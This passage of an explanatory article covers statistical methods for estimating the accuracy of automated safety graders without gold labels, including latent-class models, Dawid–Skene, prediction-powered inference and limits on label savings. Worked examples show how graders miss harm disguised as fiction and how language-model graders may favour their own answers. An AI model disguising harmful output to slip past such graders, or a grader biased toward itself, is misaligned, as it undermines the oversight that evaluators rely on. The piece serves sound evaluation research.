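To find the first grader's error rates, multiply its covariances with the other two and divide by the covariance between those two. Call the result *C*₁. In this example *C*₁ is 0.0784, and its square root is 0.28. Then

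sensitivity = *p*₁ + √*C*₁ × √((1 − prevalence) / prevalence) = 0.24 + 0.28 × 2 = 80%,

false alarm rate = *p*₁ − √*C*₁ × √(prevalence / (1 − prevalence)) = 0.24 − 0.28 × 0.5 = 10%.

Both formulas start from the grader's flag rate, which would equal both its sensitivity and its false alarm rate if it flagged at random. The formulas then use the grader's covariance with the other graders to separate the two estimates.

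Pepe and Janes wrote that they had no intuitive explanation for why the prevalence depends only on *V*. A possible explanation is that the quality of the graders cancels out of *V*. Under conditional independence, *t* equals prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − 2 × prevalence) × *J*₁*J*₂*J*₃, and the square root in the denominator of *V* contains the same three *J*s. Dividing leaves (1 − 2 × prevalence) / √(prevalence × (1 − prevalence)), the skewness of the true labels, which grows as harmful responses become rarer.

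The method can also identify a weak grader whose flag rate looks normal. Suppose the third grader again flags 24% of responses, but shares flags with each of the other two on only 8% of responses, while those two still share flags on 13.6%. Its covariance with each of them is 0.08 − 0.0576, or 0.0224. *C*₃ is then 0.0224² / 0.0784, or 0.0064, with a square root of 0.08. If *V* is still 1.5, the third grader has a sensitivity of 40% and a false alarm rate of 20%, while the estimates for the first two don't change.

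With the 1,000 responses in the original example, the standard error is about 1.9 percentage points for the prevalence and 4.2 points for each sensitivity. An expert would have to label about 450 of the responses to get equally precise estimates. Proponents see this as the method's main attraction, because running three automated graders costs far less than 450 expert labels.

The estimates become much less precise when harm is rare. With the same graders and a prevalence of 2%, the standard error of each sensitivity is about 25 points for 1,000 responses, which is too large to be useful. Reducing it to 2.5 points takes around 100,000 responses. Grading that many may be practical with automated graders, but the standard errors cover only sampling noise and assume that conditional independence holds exactly.

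### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

For larger panels or more than two labels, evaluators usually use an iterative method. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed it for errors in patient records and applied it to five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery. The method uses expectation–maximisation (EM), a general procedure for fitting models when some of the data are missing, in this case the true labels.

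The idea is that either half of the problem would be easy if the other half were solved. With the true labels, anyone could count each grader's errors, and with the error rates, anyone could calculate how likely each response is to be harmful. The algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Give each response a provisional label, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the provisional labels as the truth and calculate the prevalence and each grader's sensitivity and false alarm rate.
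3. Use those rates and Bayes' rule to calculate, for each response, the probability that it is harmful given its votes.
4. Repeat step 2 with these probabilities as weights, so that a response with a 78% probability of being harmful counts as 0.78 of a harmful response and 0.22 of a safe one.
5. Continue until the estimates stop changing.

In the three-grader example with 10,000 responses, all three graders flag 1,032, exactly two flag 984, exactly one flags 2,136, and none flags 5,848.

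| | Prevalence | Sensitivity | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 20.2% | 83.7% | 8.9% |
| After one round | 19.7% | 81.2% | 9.9% |
| After two rounds | 19.7% | 80.7% | 10.1% |
| At convergence | 20.0% | 80.0% | 10.0% |

Comparing the graders with the majority vote overstates their accuracy, partly because each grader's own vote helps decide the majority. The later rounds correct this by accounting for the chance that the majority is wrong. At convergence, a response has a 99% probability of being harmful if all three graders flagged it, 78% if two did, 9% if one did and 0.3% if none did. A good grader's vote changes these probabilities more than a poor one's, whereas a simple majority vote counts every grader equally.

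The steps are the same with more than two labels, but each grader has a table of error rates instead of two numbers. The table lists how often the grader gives each label for each true class.

Dawid and Skene describe their procedure as "slow but sure". Each round improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is better only than its near neighbours. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, warn that this happens often and that a poor majority vote is sometimes the cause. Running the algorithm from several starting points is a sensible precaution.

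Walter and Irwig fitted the same model to real data from three experienced radiologists. Each had independently examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining of the lungs. All three found no thickening in 1,513 cases and all three found it in 34. The table gives the model's estimates, with standard errors in parentheses, and cruder estimates based on the majority opinion.

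| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 1.1% (0.4) | 3.5% (0.5) | 1.0% (0.3) |
| Missed cases | 23.5% (11.2) | 35.6% (17.1) | 25.1% (11.9) |
| Missed cases by majority opinion | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |

The model estimated the prevalence at 5.4%, and the formulas for three graders give the same estimates from the counts. As in the invented example, the readers look more accurate when they are judged against the majority opinion. The model's estimates of the miss rates are very uncertain because they rest on only about 90 cases (5.4% of 1,692 men). Walter and Irwig also warn that the second reader is not necessarily the least accurate. The second reader may have used different criteria, or the first and third may have made the same mistakes, which would also have made them agree more with each other.

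### Two graders and two populations

An evaluator with only two graders can make up for the missing third by dividing the items into two groups. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that this works if prevalence differs between the groups and each grader's error rates are the same in both. A grader's flag rate then differs between the groups by its *J* times the difference in prevalence, so the ratio of the two graders' differences equals the ratio of their *J*s. The covariances within the groups supply the remaining information. If prevalence were the same in both groups, the second group would only duplicate the information from the first.

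Hui and Walter's example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine. One group was 555 people from a school district in the southern United States, and the other was 1,322 people from a study at the Missouri State Sanatorium. They estimated a prevalence of 2.7% in the first group and 71.7% in the second. According to their model, the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and had a false alarm rate of 0.7%, while the Tine test missed 3.1% and had a false alarm rate of 1.6%.

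Hui and Walter could partly check these results, because laboratory cultures had confirmed tuberculosis in 362 patients. The two tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% of these patients. This is a real success for a method that used no confirmed diagnoses, but the check covers only the miss rates, and the patients came from the same study as the sanatorium data. The example was also easy, since an older shortcut that treats the Mantoux test as perfect gave nearly the same figures for the Tine test. Hui and Walter say this shortcut is adequate when the prevalences are so far apart.

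Criminal trials are a harder case because no laboratory test can establish guilt. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel collected reports on more than 3,500 American jury trials in which the judge also recorded the verdict he or she would have given. Verdicts of guilty or not guilty are available from both judge and jury for 411 burglary or car theft trials. Joseph Gastwirth and Michael Sinclair treated judge and jury as the two graders and the two crimes as the two populations. They assumed that the share of guilty defendants differed between the crimes, but that judges' error rates were the same for both crimes, as were juries'. Spencer (2008) reports their 1998 estimates in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*

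| | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge convicts an innocent defendant | 0.0% | 39.9 points |
| Judge acquits a guilty defendant | 1.2% | 1.5 points |
| Jury convicts an innocent defendant | 0.9% | 8.9 points |
| Jury acquits a guilty defendant | 19.2% | 4.4 points |

On these estimates, judges were almost never wrong, and nearly every disagreement was a jury mistakenly acquitting a guilty defendant. The estimated rate at which judges would have convicted the innocent is zero, but two standard errors above that is about 80%, so the data hardly limit the true rate. Only cases with innocent defendants bear on that rate, and most of the 411 defendants were presumably guilty. The estimated rates of acquitting the guilty are much more precise.

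Spencer also doubts that the error rates are constant. Evidence is stronger in some trials than in others, and if judge and jury are both more likely to err when it is weak, their errors are not independent. The meaning of the model's "guilty" class is also unclear. A defendant may have committed the crime although the prosecution failed to prove it, and Spencer points out that the correct verdict then depends on whether "correct" refers to the facts or to the legal standard of proof.

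An evaluator with two safety graders could divide responses in a similar way, for example into ordinary conversations and deliberate attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The prevalence of harm would almost certainly differ between the two groups, but the graders might also make more errors on the second, where harmful content is often disguised. More generally, a division that produces a large difference in prevalence may well change the error rates. In medicine, Hui and Walter suggest age groups as possible populations, but Walter and Irwig note that breast tissue changes with age, so the error rates of mammography may change too.

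### The same idea in machine learning

Computer scientists later approached the problem from the side of classifiers. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell start from agreement rates in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, and their first result uses the equation relating two graders' mean error to their disagreement rate. That equation left the share of items that both get wrong undetermined. If errors are independent, this share is simply the product of the two error rates, so

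2 × agreement rate − 1 = (1 − 2*e*₁)(1 − 2*e*₂).

Three classifiers give three such equations for three unknown error rates. The solution is exact if all three classifiers are right more than half the time.

This result assumes that graders' errors are independent over all items, which is slightly different from conditional independence, where errors are independent within each class. In the three-grader example, each pair agrees on 79.2% of responses, which gives an estimated error rate of 11.8%, compared with the true rate of 12%. The estimate is slightly low because the graders are wrong more often on harmful responses than on safe ones, so their errors coincide a little more often than independence over all items would imply. The method also estimates only a grader's overall error rate, not its sensitivity.

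Platanios and colleagues applied their methods to NELL, a program that learns categories such as "city" or "fruit" from text. One of its classifiers looks at the spelling of a phrase, such as whether it ends in "burgh", and another looks at the words around it, such as "mayor of". Because these classifiers use different evidence, their errors could plausibly be independent. Language-model graders that read the same response against the same rubric don't have separate evidence in this way. On two real data sets, Platanios and colleagues estimated accuracy to within a few percentage points without labels, though some of their methods relax the independence assumption.

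Parisi and colleagues rank classifiers by arranging the covariances of all pairs in a square table. Under conditional independence, each entry off the diagonal is the product of the two classifiers' *J* values and a common factor that depends on prevalence. A standard calculation finds the table's leading eigenvector, which gives the *J* values up to a common scale. This is enough to rank the classifiers without estimating the prevalence.

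Changing the sign of every classifier's number leaves the table of products unchanged, so Parisi and colleagues have to assume that most classifiers beat chance. They also use these numbers to weight the classifiers' votes. In their tests, the weighted vote was usually more accurate than the simple majority and provided a better starting point for the Dawid–Skene algorithm. However, the ranking weights sensitivity and the false alarm rate equally, so an evaluator who cares mainly about missed harm may prefer a different order.

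Steinhardt and Liang proved the most general of these results. Three sources of evidence that are independent given the true class are enough to recover the class shares and the complete tables of error rates for any number of classes, though not which class is which, and two sources are too few. The proof assumes no particular mathematical form for the classifiers' scores, and it also covers losses that depend on a classifier's confidence. To match names to classes, Steinhardt and Liang choose the assignment under which the classifier performs best, and they call the resulting estimate the "optimistic risk".

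The number of items needed rises, and can become impractical, as the rarest class becomes rarer and as the classifiers become worse at telling classes apart. If their votes are unrelated to the true class, no amount of data is enough.

### When a ranking is enough

Developers often want to know which of several models gives the fewest harmful answers and don't need the exact rate. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) ask when automated graders' scores determine this ranking. They represent graders and tested models as points on a simplex, a shape with one corner for each possible score (a line segment for two scores, a triangle for three).

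For two scores the requirements are surprisingly light. One grader is enough if it beats chance and has the same error rates on every tested model, a condition that they call strong constancy. A model's flagged share is then

false alarm rate + *J* × prevalence,

which rises with prevalence whenever *J* is positive. The model with more flags therefore really is the more harmful one, even if the grader is poor and nobody knows its error rates.

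Graders may also favour their own answers. Vossler and colleagues allow for this with a weaker condition, under which a grader's error rates may differ when it grades itself but must otherwise be constant. They prove that two graders and four tested models are then enough.

If the grader's error rates differ between models, it can rank the models wrongly. Suppose model A responds harmfully 5% of the time and model B 8%, and the grader has a false alarm rate of 2% on both. If it catches 80% of A's harmful responses but only 40% of B's, perhaps because B's are less direct, it will flag 5.9% of A's responses and 5.0% of B's, making B appear safer even though it is harmful more often.

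With three or more scores, even strong constancy isn't sufficient in general. The following example has two models and a grader that scores answers from 1 to 3.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers scored 1, 2 and 3 | 30%, 36%, 34% | 40%, 20%, 40% |
| Mean true score if the grader makes no errors | 2.04 | 2.00 |
| Mean true score if it gives a 3 to 40% of the answers that deserve a 2 | 1.80 | 1.87 |

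The grader treats both models alike in each case, but the ranking depends on which case is true. Vossler and colleagues regard this as a formal basis for the common advice to ask graders for a yes or no instead of a score on a longer scale.

They also state that no averaging or ensemble method can overcome the limit. This claim goes further than their theorem, which only covers how often each grader gives each score. Dawid and Skene's method also uses the combinations of scores that different graders give to the same answer. If three graders err independently and can tell all the scores apart, an evaluator can use Steinhardt and Liang's result to recover each model's true distribution of scores, and therefore the ranking. The limit still applies to an evaluator who is unwilling to assume independence.

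Since constancy rarely holds exactly, Vossler and colleagues built a statistical model that lets the user vary how far graders may depart from it. On three of the five benchmarks they tested, GPQA, MT-Bench and SummEval, the estimated rankings hardly changed even under large departures, and their correlation with the original rankings stayed above 0.95. The correlation fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH, where many models had similar scores, and to 0.77 on MMLU Pro.

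They then compared the rankings with known answers or human scores. For GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, two graders of deliberately modest ability, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, marked the answers. Averaging their scores produced a ranking that correlated 0.92 with the true one, about as well as the new model's ranking did. The two methods differed in their stated uncertainty. Bootstrap intervals, which allow only for sampling noise, should have contained 95% of the true ranks but contained 56%. The new model's intervals, which also allow for unknown grader errors, contained 89%. On Omni-MATH the figures were 37% and 74%, so even the wider intervals were too narrow there.

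## The case that only outside labels establish accuracy

In the three-grader example, the latent-class model recovered the exact error rates because the graders erred independently given the true label. Sceptics object that the votes alone can't establish this independence. Graders whose errors are correlated could produce the same votes while missing more than 40% of the harmful responses.

### A counterexample with a perfect fit

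Suppose 1,000 responses fall into three groups. The first has 200 plainly harmful responses, and each grader flags 80% of them. The second has 100 responses whose harm is disguised, perhaps as dialogue in a short story, and each grader flags only 10% of them. The third has 700 safe responses, and each grader also flags 10% of them. The graders err independently within each group.

The graders flag disguised harm exactly as often as safe text, so their votes show only two groups of responses, 200 flagged 80% of the time and 800 flagged 10% of the time. On average, each grader flags 24% of responses, each pair jointly flags 13.6%, and all three flag 10.32%. These figures are the same as in the earlier example, so the latent-class model again gives a prevalence of 20%, a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. The false alarm rate is correct, but the true prevalence is 30%, and each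 grader catches 170 of the 300 harmful responses, a sensitivity of about 57%.

| Graders that flag | Responses | Harmful, by the latent-class model | Actually harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 103.2 | 102.4 | 102.5 |
| Two | 98.4 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| One | 213.6 | 19.2 | 43.5 |
| None | 584.8 | 1.6 | 74.5 |

Most of the error is in the last row, which covers responses that no grader flagged. The model's estimate is that 0.3% of these responses are harmful, but the actual share is about one in eight.

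Conditional independence fails here, since two graders both flag 43% of the harmful responses and independent errors would give 32%. But an evaluator can't calculate the 43% without knowing which responses are harmful. The check that Walter and Irwig suggest for four or more graders doesn't help either. However many graders there are, the expected votes are still consistent with 200 harmful responses, and adding graders with the same weakness only reduces the standard error of the wrong estimate.

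Even adding a better grader can produce misleading estimates. Suppose a fourth automated grader flags 80% of harmful responses, disguised or not, and 10% of safe ones. The other three treat disguised harm as safe, so the model counts the fourth grader's 80 correct flags on disguised harm as false alarms. The model still fits the data perfectly, but it estimates the fourth grader's false alarm rate at 18.75% (150 of 800) and the others' at 10%, which makes the best grader on the panel look like the worst.

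The exact fit depends on graders flagging disguised harm at the same rate as safe text. If they flagged it 30% of the time, for example, the votes would reflect a third group. But with three graders, fitting the model uses all the vote frequencies, leaving none to detect that group.

### Two tests against known truth

Real data sets with both votes and true labels show how large such errors can be. Pepe and Janes fitted the latent-class model to three hearing tests on 666 people, then compared the results with a gold-standard measurement of the same people's hearing.

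| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases, latent-class model | 15.9% | 23.8% | 10.2% |
| Missed cases, gold standard | 33.6% | 37.5% | 24.9% |
| False alarm rate, latent-class model | 12.9% | 13.3% | 31.2% |
| False alarm rate, gold standard | 40.1% | 36.0% | 53.7% |

The model estimated the prevalence of impairment at 54%, but the true figure was 42%. Its probabilities for individuals were also far too extreme. For the 207 people who failed all three tests, the estimated probability of impairment was 99%, but only 63% of them were impaired. For the 162 who passed all three, it was less than 1%, but 23% were impaired. Based on the model's probabilities, a simple rule would be to diagnose anyone who fails two or more tests. That rule missed 30% of the impaired people and wrongly diagnosed 42% of the unimpaired.

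Putting the true prevalence and error rates into the covariance formula from the previous section shows that hearing impairment accounts for only about 15% of the covariance between the first two tests (0.017 out of 0.111). The rest must come from something else the tests have in common, but the model wrongly treated all of the covariance as evidence of accuracy.

The other test comes from a survey. Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau (2008), in *Good item or bad—can latent class analysis tell?*, asked University of Maryland graduates much the same question in three different wordings, about whether they had ever received a D or an F. The registrar's records showed who had. Spencer gives the results for 954 graduates.

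| Question | Missed, latent-class model | Missed, records | False alarms, latent-class model | False alarms, records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did you ever receive a D or F? | 2.1% | 26.2% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Did you ever receive an unsatisfactory or failing grade? | 45.1% | 59.0% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| What was your worst grade? | 1.2% | 25.0% | 3.2% | 2.9% |

These graduates are close to a real case of disguised harm, because someone who has forgotten a bad grade, or prefers not to mention it, will probably deny it every time they are asked. On the first and third questions, about a quarter of those with a D or F denied it, but the model estimated 1% to 2%. The model's error rates imply that 45% of the graduates had received a D or F, while the error rates from the records imply 60%.

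The survey also gives some support to latent-class models. Kreuter and colleagues note that the model correctly identified the worst question, and they judge the method good qualitatively but weak at estimating the size of the errors. In the hearing data, the model also ranked the three tests correctly by missed cases. An evaluator who only wants to find the weakest grader on a panel may therefore get a usable answer from votes, unless one grader catches what all the others miss.

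### When the estimates are too favourable

In 11 of the 12 comparisons in these two tables, the latent-class error rate is lower than the true error rate. In 1988 John Uebersax gave conditions under which this must happen, and Spencer extended the result. The argument distinguishes the true label from the latent class, which is whatever two-way division of the items best explains the votes. In the counterexample, the true label is "harmful", while the latent class is "plainly harmful".

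The result has two conditions:

- Measured against the latent class, the grader does no worse than chance, so its miss rate and false alarm rate add up to at most 100%.
- Once an item's latent class is fixed, its true label carries no further information about the votes.

If both conditions hold, the grader's true miss rate and true false alarm rate are each at least as high as the latent-class rates. Some truly harmful items belong to the latent "harmful" class and the rest to the latent "safe" class. By the second condition, the grader flags those in the "harmful" class at its latent-class sensitivity and those in the "safe" class at its latent-class false alarm rate. Its true sensitivity is a weighted average of these two rates, and by the first condition that average can't exceed the latent-class sensitivity. In the counterexample, the true sensitivity is two-thirds of 80% plus one-third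 of 10%, or 57%. The same reasoning applies to false alarms.

The result doesn't cover prevalence, which the model overestimated in the hearing data and underestimated in the survey. It also doesn't cover sampling error, which can push an estimate either way in a small sample. Spencer suggests that chance or a misspecified model caused the one exception in the survey. He divides the total error of a latent-class estimate into misspecification, "invalidity" (the gap between the latent class and the truth) and sampling error, which is the only one of the three that more votes reduce.

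The second condition is also impossible to check from votes. Spencer constructs a case in which an observed feature of each item determines every vote, and the feature is related to the true label even within a latent class. The latent-class false alarm rate is then close to 100%, although the true rate is 50%.

Where the conditions are plausible, a latent-class error rate can serve as a lower bound on the true rate. Spencer applies a version that allows for such observed features to 271 American criminal trials from 2000 and 2001, in which judges recorded the verdict they would have given and both judge and jury rated the strength of the evidence. He estimated that juries convicted 25% of innocent defendants and judges 37%. Ignoring sampling error, his bounds imply that the true rate could be at most 0.3 percentage points lower for juries, but as much as 18 points lower for judges. A safety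 evaluator could use the result in the same way. If a latent-class analysis gives a grader a high error rate, the true rate is probably at least that high, but a grader with a low estimated rate may still be inaccurate.

### Correcting a flag rate

Gold labels supply what the votes leave out, namely how often the grader flags truly harmful and truly safe responses. The relation between the flagged share and the prevalence can then be solved for the prevalence:

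prevalence = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. In the counterexample, it gives (24 − 10) / (56.7 − 10), or 30%, with the true sensitivity and (24 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 20%, with the latent-class sensitivity. In the survey, 45.5% of graduates admitted to a D or F on the first question. Correcting that figure with the error rates from the records gives (45.5 − 2.9) / (73.8 − 2.9), or 60%.

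Lee and colleagues recommend the correction for language-model graders and add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the flagged share. Let *F* be the flagged share of *n* responses and *P* the corrected prevalence. Let *A* be the false alarm rate, estimated from *m*₀ safe responses with gold labels, and *S* the sensitivity, estimated from *m*₁ harmful ones. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the variance is

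[*F*(1 − *F*)/*n* + (1 − *P*)² × *A*(1 − *A*)/*m*₀ + *P*² × *S*(1 − *S*)/*m*₁] / (*S* − *A*)².

Grading more responses reduces only the first term. The divisor makes a weak grader expensive, because it magnifies every uncertainty as *S* approaches *A*.

Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 graded answers and 200 gold labels. Nominal 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the two kinds of error canceled. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. On real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time for all six tested models. These intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models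 of similar quality.

An evaluator who has gold labels could ignore the grader and report the share of labelled responses that are harmful. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise than this. If the grader's sensitivity equals its specificity, the correction is not more precise at any prevalence unless both exceed about 85%. With large samples, their condition implies that both must exceed 98% if only 2% of responses are harmful. None of the seven graders they tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

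### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a few gold labels with many machine predictions in a different way, which makes no assumption about how accurate the predictions are. The evaluator has the grader label everything and measures its average error on the items with gold labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this average the "rectifier". Subtracting it from the flagged share gives the estimate:

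estimate = flagged share of unlabelled items − average of (grader's label − gold label).

In the counterexample, the grader flags 24% of a random sample and an expert finds 30% of it harmful. The rectifier is −6 points, and 24 − (−6) gives 30%. The grader's particular weakness doesn't matter, because the labelled sample contains disguised harm in the same proportion as the rest. For *n* gold labels and *N* unlabelled items, the 95% interval is

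estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the grader's errors / *n* + variance of the grader's labels / *N*).

Survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator". The interval is valid for large random samples if both sets of items come from the same population and nobody used the gold labels to develop the grader.

If the grader is poor, the original interval can be wider than one based on gold labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) removes this problem by weighting the grader's labels according to how well they predict the gold labels, so a useless grader gets a weight of zero. The table shows the results of applying each method to the counterexample, with gold labels on a random 200 of the 1,000 responses.

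| Method | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw flagged share | 24% | 1.4 points |
| Latent-class model, three graders | 20% | 1.9 points |
| Gold labels alone | 30% | 3.2 points |
| Correction formula | 30% | 6.5 points |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 30% | 3.5 points |
| Weighted version (weight 0.43) | 30% | 2.9 points |

The two methods without gold labels have the smallest standard errors, but the true prevalence lies more than four standard errors from either estimate. The latent-class model is precise here, but it estimates the wrong quantity. The table also shows that a grader of this quality adds little to the gold labels, since 200 labels with the grader are about as informative as 250 without it.

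### How many labels a grader can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this kind of saving is limited. The limit depends on ρ, the correlation between the grader's labels and the gold labels. For yes-or-no labels on a random sample, an unbiased estimate that uses n gold labels can be no more precise than one from n / (1 − ρ²) gold labels alone, however many responses the grader labels. The weighted version of prediction-powered inference comes as close to this limit as any method can.

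Their main theorem concerns graders that are no more capable than the model they evaluate. If the grader's agreement with the gold labels is at least 50% but no higher than the tested model's score, ρ² is at most one half. Such a grader can at best halve the number of gold labels needed.

For example, suppose a tested model responds safely 98% of the time and the grader is right 98% of the time. Then 1,000 responses include 20 harmful ones, and the grader makes 20 errors. If it catches all the harmful responses, its errors are all false alarms, and only half of its 40 flags are correct. If it misses some, it makes correspondingly fewer false alarms, so its sensitivity falls and still only half of its flags are correct. When harm is rare, ρ² is roughly sensitivity times the share of flags that are correct, so here it can't exceed about one half.

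The theorem's limit applies when the grader's accuracy is no higher than the tested model's score, which in a safety evaluation is the share of safe responses. If 98% of responses are safe, the limit applies to any grader that errs on 2% or more of them, even if it is far more capable than the tested model in other respects. Estimating a harm rate of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 random gold labels, and such a grader can't reduce that number below about 375.

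In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, graders usually saved fewer labels than the theorem allows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they saved less than half of the labels except when leading models of the time evaluated the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 came close to saving half of the labels for some tested models but never reached half. Using the grader's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. These graders date from 2024, but the theorem holds for any grader that meets its condition.

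They also show that a grader can misrank models that are better than it is. Suppose the task is to sort items into two classes, and every tested model is right wherever the grader is. The tested models then differ only on items that the grader gets wrong, where each correct answer lowers a model's agreement with the grader. Ranking the models by agreement therefore reverses their true order. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B's answers to MMLU, 79% of them correct, served as the answer key for ten leading models. The resulting ranking was very different from the true one.

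The limit on label savings rises when grading is easier than the task. A grader that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the tested model could in principle reduce the number of labels needed by up to 95%. Sampling some kinds of response more heavily than others may also help, but Dorner and colleagues found that this rarely overcame the limit for the strongest models.

### Combining gold labels with a panel's votes

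A few gold labels can show that a latent-class model is wrong, though measuring prevalence precisely takes many more. In the counterexample, an expert who reads 100 of the responses that none of the three graders flagged should find about 13 harmful ones, while the latent-class model predicts fewer than one.

Albert and Dodd warned in 2004 that latent-class estimates can depend heavily on what the analyst assumes about how the tests' errors are related. In *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* (2008), they fit two families of latent-class models to all of the patients, using the true diagnosis for those who have one. The patients with a true diagnosis can be chosen at random or according to their test results, as when doctors mainly biopsy patients with a positive scan. Albert and Dodd found it easier to choose between competing models once some true diagnoses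 were available, and they applied the method to digital X-rays for stomach cancer.

According to a summary in the National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, having gold labels for even a small percentage of items made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. This weakens the sceptics' objection to latent-class models themselves, but their case for outside labels still stands. Once some gold labels tie the latent class to the truth, the votes on the remaining items can add information.

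### Error rates from another system

Gold labels on one system's responses may not be informative about another's. Suppose an evaluator tests the graders in the counterexample on a different chatbot, whose harmful responses are all plain. With perfect labels, the evaluator would measure a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. Using these rates to correct the 24% flagged share for the chatbot in the counterexample gives a prevalence of 20%, the same wrong estimate as the latent-class model's.

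Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the size of this error. For harmful responses, their formula becomes

bias = [prevalence × (change in sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × (change in false alarm rate)] / (old sensitivity − old false alarm rate).

In the example, this is 0.3 × (56.7% − 80%) / 0.7, or −10 points. More votes from the same grader will not always fix the problem. If the grader catches fewer than half of the harmful responses of some kind, a majority vote over independent runs catches even fewer.

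The clearest sign of the problem comes from AgentRewardBench, a set of web-browsing tasks in which experts judged whether AI agents had succeeded. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which three graders recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. They did not rerun that analysis and caution that length may not be the cause, but an agent that succeeds slowly would still get less credit than one that succeeds quickly.

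Ameur and colleagues also simulated four agents whose runs differed in ways that changed the grader's error rates. Correcting all four agents' scores with one pair of error rates gave biases of up to 24.5 points and never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts. Labelling a random sample of each agent's own runs kept the bias below 0.3 points. Estimating separate error rates for 48 types of run worked less well, with an average error of almost 8 points even after 4,800 labels. The researchers built the problem into the simulation, so the results show that labelling a random sample solves the problem but not how common the problem is.

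The correction formula and prediction-powered inference can give different estimates when the tested system changes. Suppose the labels come from the chatbot in the counterexample, and a newer version responds harmfully only 10% of the time, with the same mix of plain and disguised harm. The grader flags 14.7% of the new responses. The correction formula gives the right answer, 10%, because the grader's error rates haven't changed. Prediction-powered inference adds the six-point adjustment from the old labels and gives 20.7%. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction formula for this reason, despite its larger variance. But if a newer version also disguises a larger share of its harm, both methods fail, and the evaluator needs new labels.

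### The cost and errors of human labels

Many evaluators hoped to avoid collecting new labels for every system, and not only because of the cost. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of automated grading, notes that disagreement between annotators limits reproducibility when evaluation must run continuously. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests language models on business decisions, describes human evaluation as the best method for open-ended tasks but acknowledges that a second group of experts would produce different numbers. Extending the benchmark to newer models also becomes impractical once the original experts are unavailable.

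Experts make mistakes too, and Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, show that errors in the reference standard distort the measured accuracy of any test compared with it. The distortion can be severe when harmful responses are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses are harmful, a grader labels every response correctly, and an expert finds all 20 but also calls 2% of the safe ones harmful. The expert then labels about 40 responses harmful. Measured against those labels, the perfect grader appears to have a sensitivity of about 50%.

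Having several experts label each item reduces such errors, but it can take many experts. *As if sand were stone*, a study of reference labels in medicine, calculates that a 95% accurate set takes ten raters if each is right 81% of the time. A simple majority of fully independent raters would reach that level with about five, but three would only reach about 91%, and the usual number is one to three, according to the study. It also describes its estimate of ten as optimistic, because voting helps less when raters' errors are related. Related errors therefore limit human panels as well as panels of language models.

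These objections show that gold labels are imperfect evidence, but not that votes can replace them. In the counterexample, an expert who mislabels a few responses at random would still find many harmful ones among those that no grader flagged. An expert fooled by the same disguises as the graders would not, and her labels would appear to confirm the 20%. The expert's most important qualification is the ability to recognise the harm that graders miss, so an evaluator who suspects disguised instructions for making a toxin needs a chemist more than additional general annotators.

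## The view that there is often no single truth to recover

According to the fourth position, many responses have no single correct label, whereas the earlier positions assume that every response has one. For example, a chemist can tell whether instructions for making a toxin would work, but she can't settle in the same way whether a reply that explains safer drug injection is harmful. Nobody may have defined the concept, the rubric may allow several readings, or informed people may apply the same reading differently. If so, a grader has no single error rate on those responses, and adding votes or experts can't reveal one.

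Some of these cases are easier to resolve than others. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls a task ambiguous if it lacks the context needed to infer what a speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". A question about the lethal dose of a painkiller is ambiguous because it could come from a worried parent or from someone planning self-harm, and the rest of the conversation might show which. The term "meaningful help" is vague, so adding context would not settle what it means.

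### Two meanings of a correct verdict

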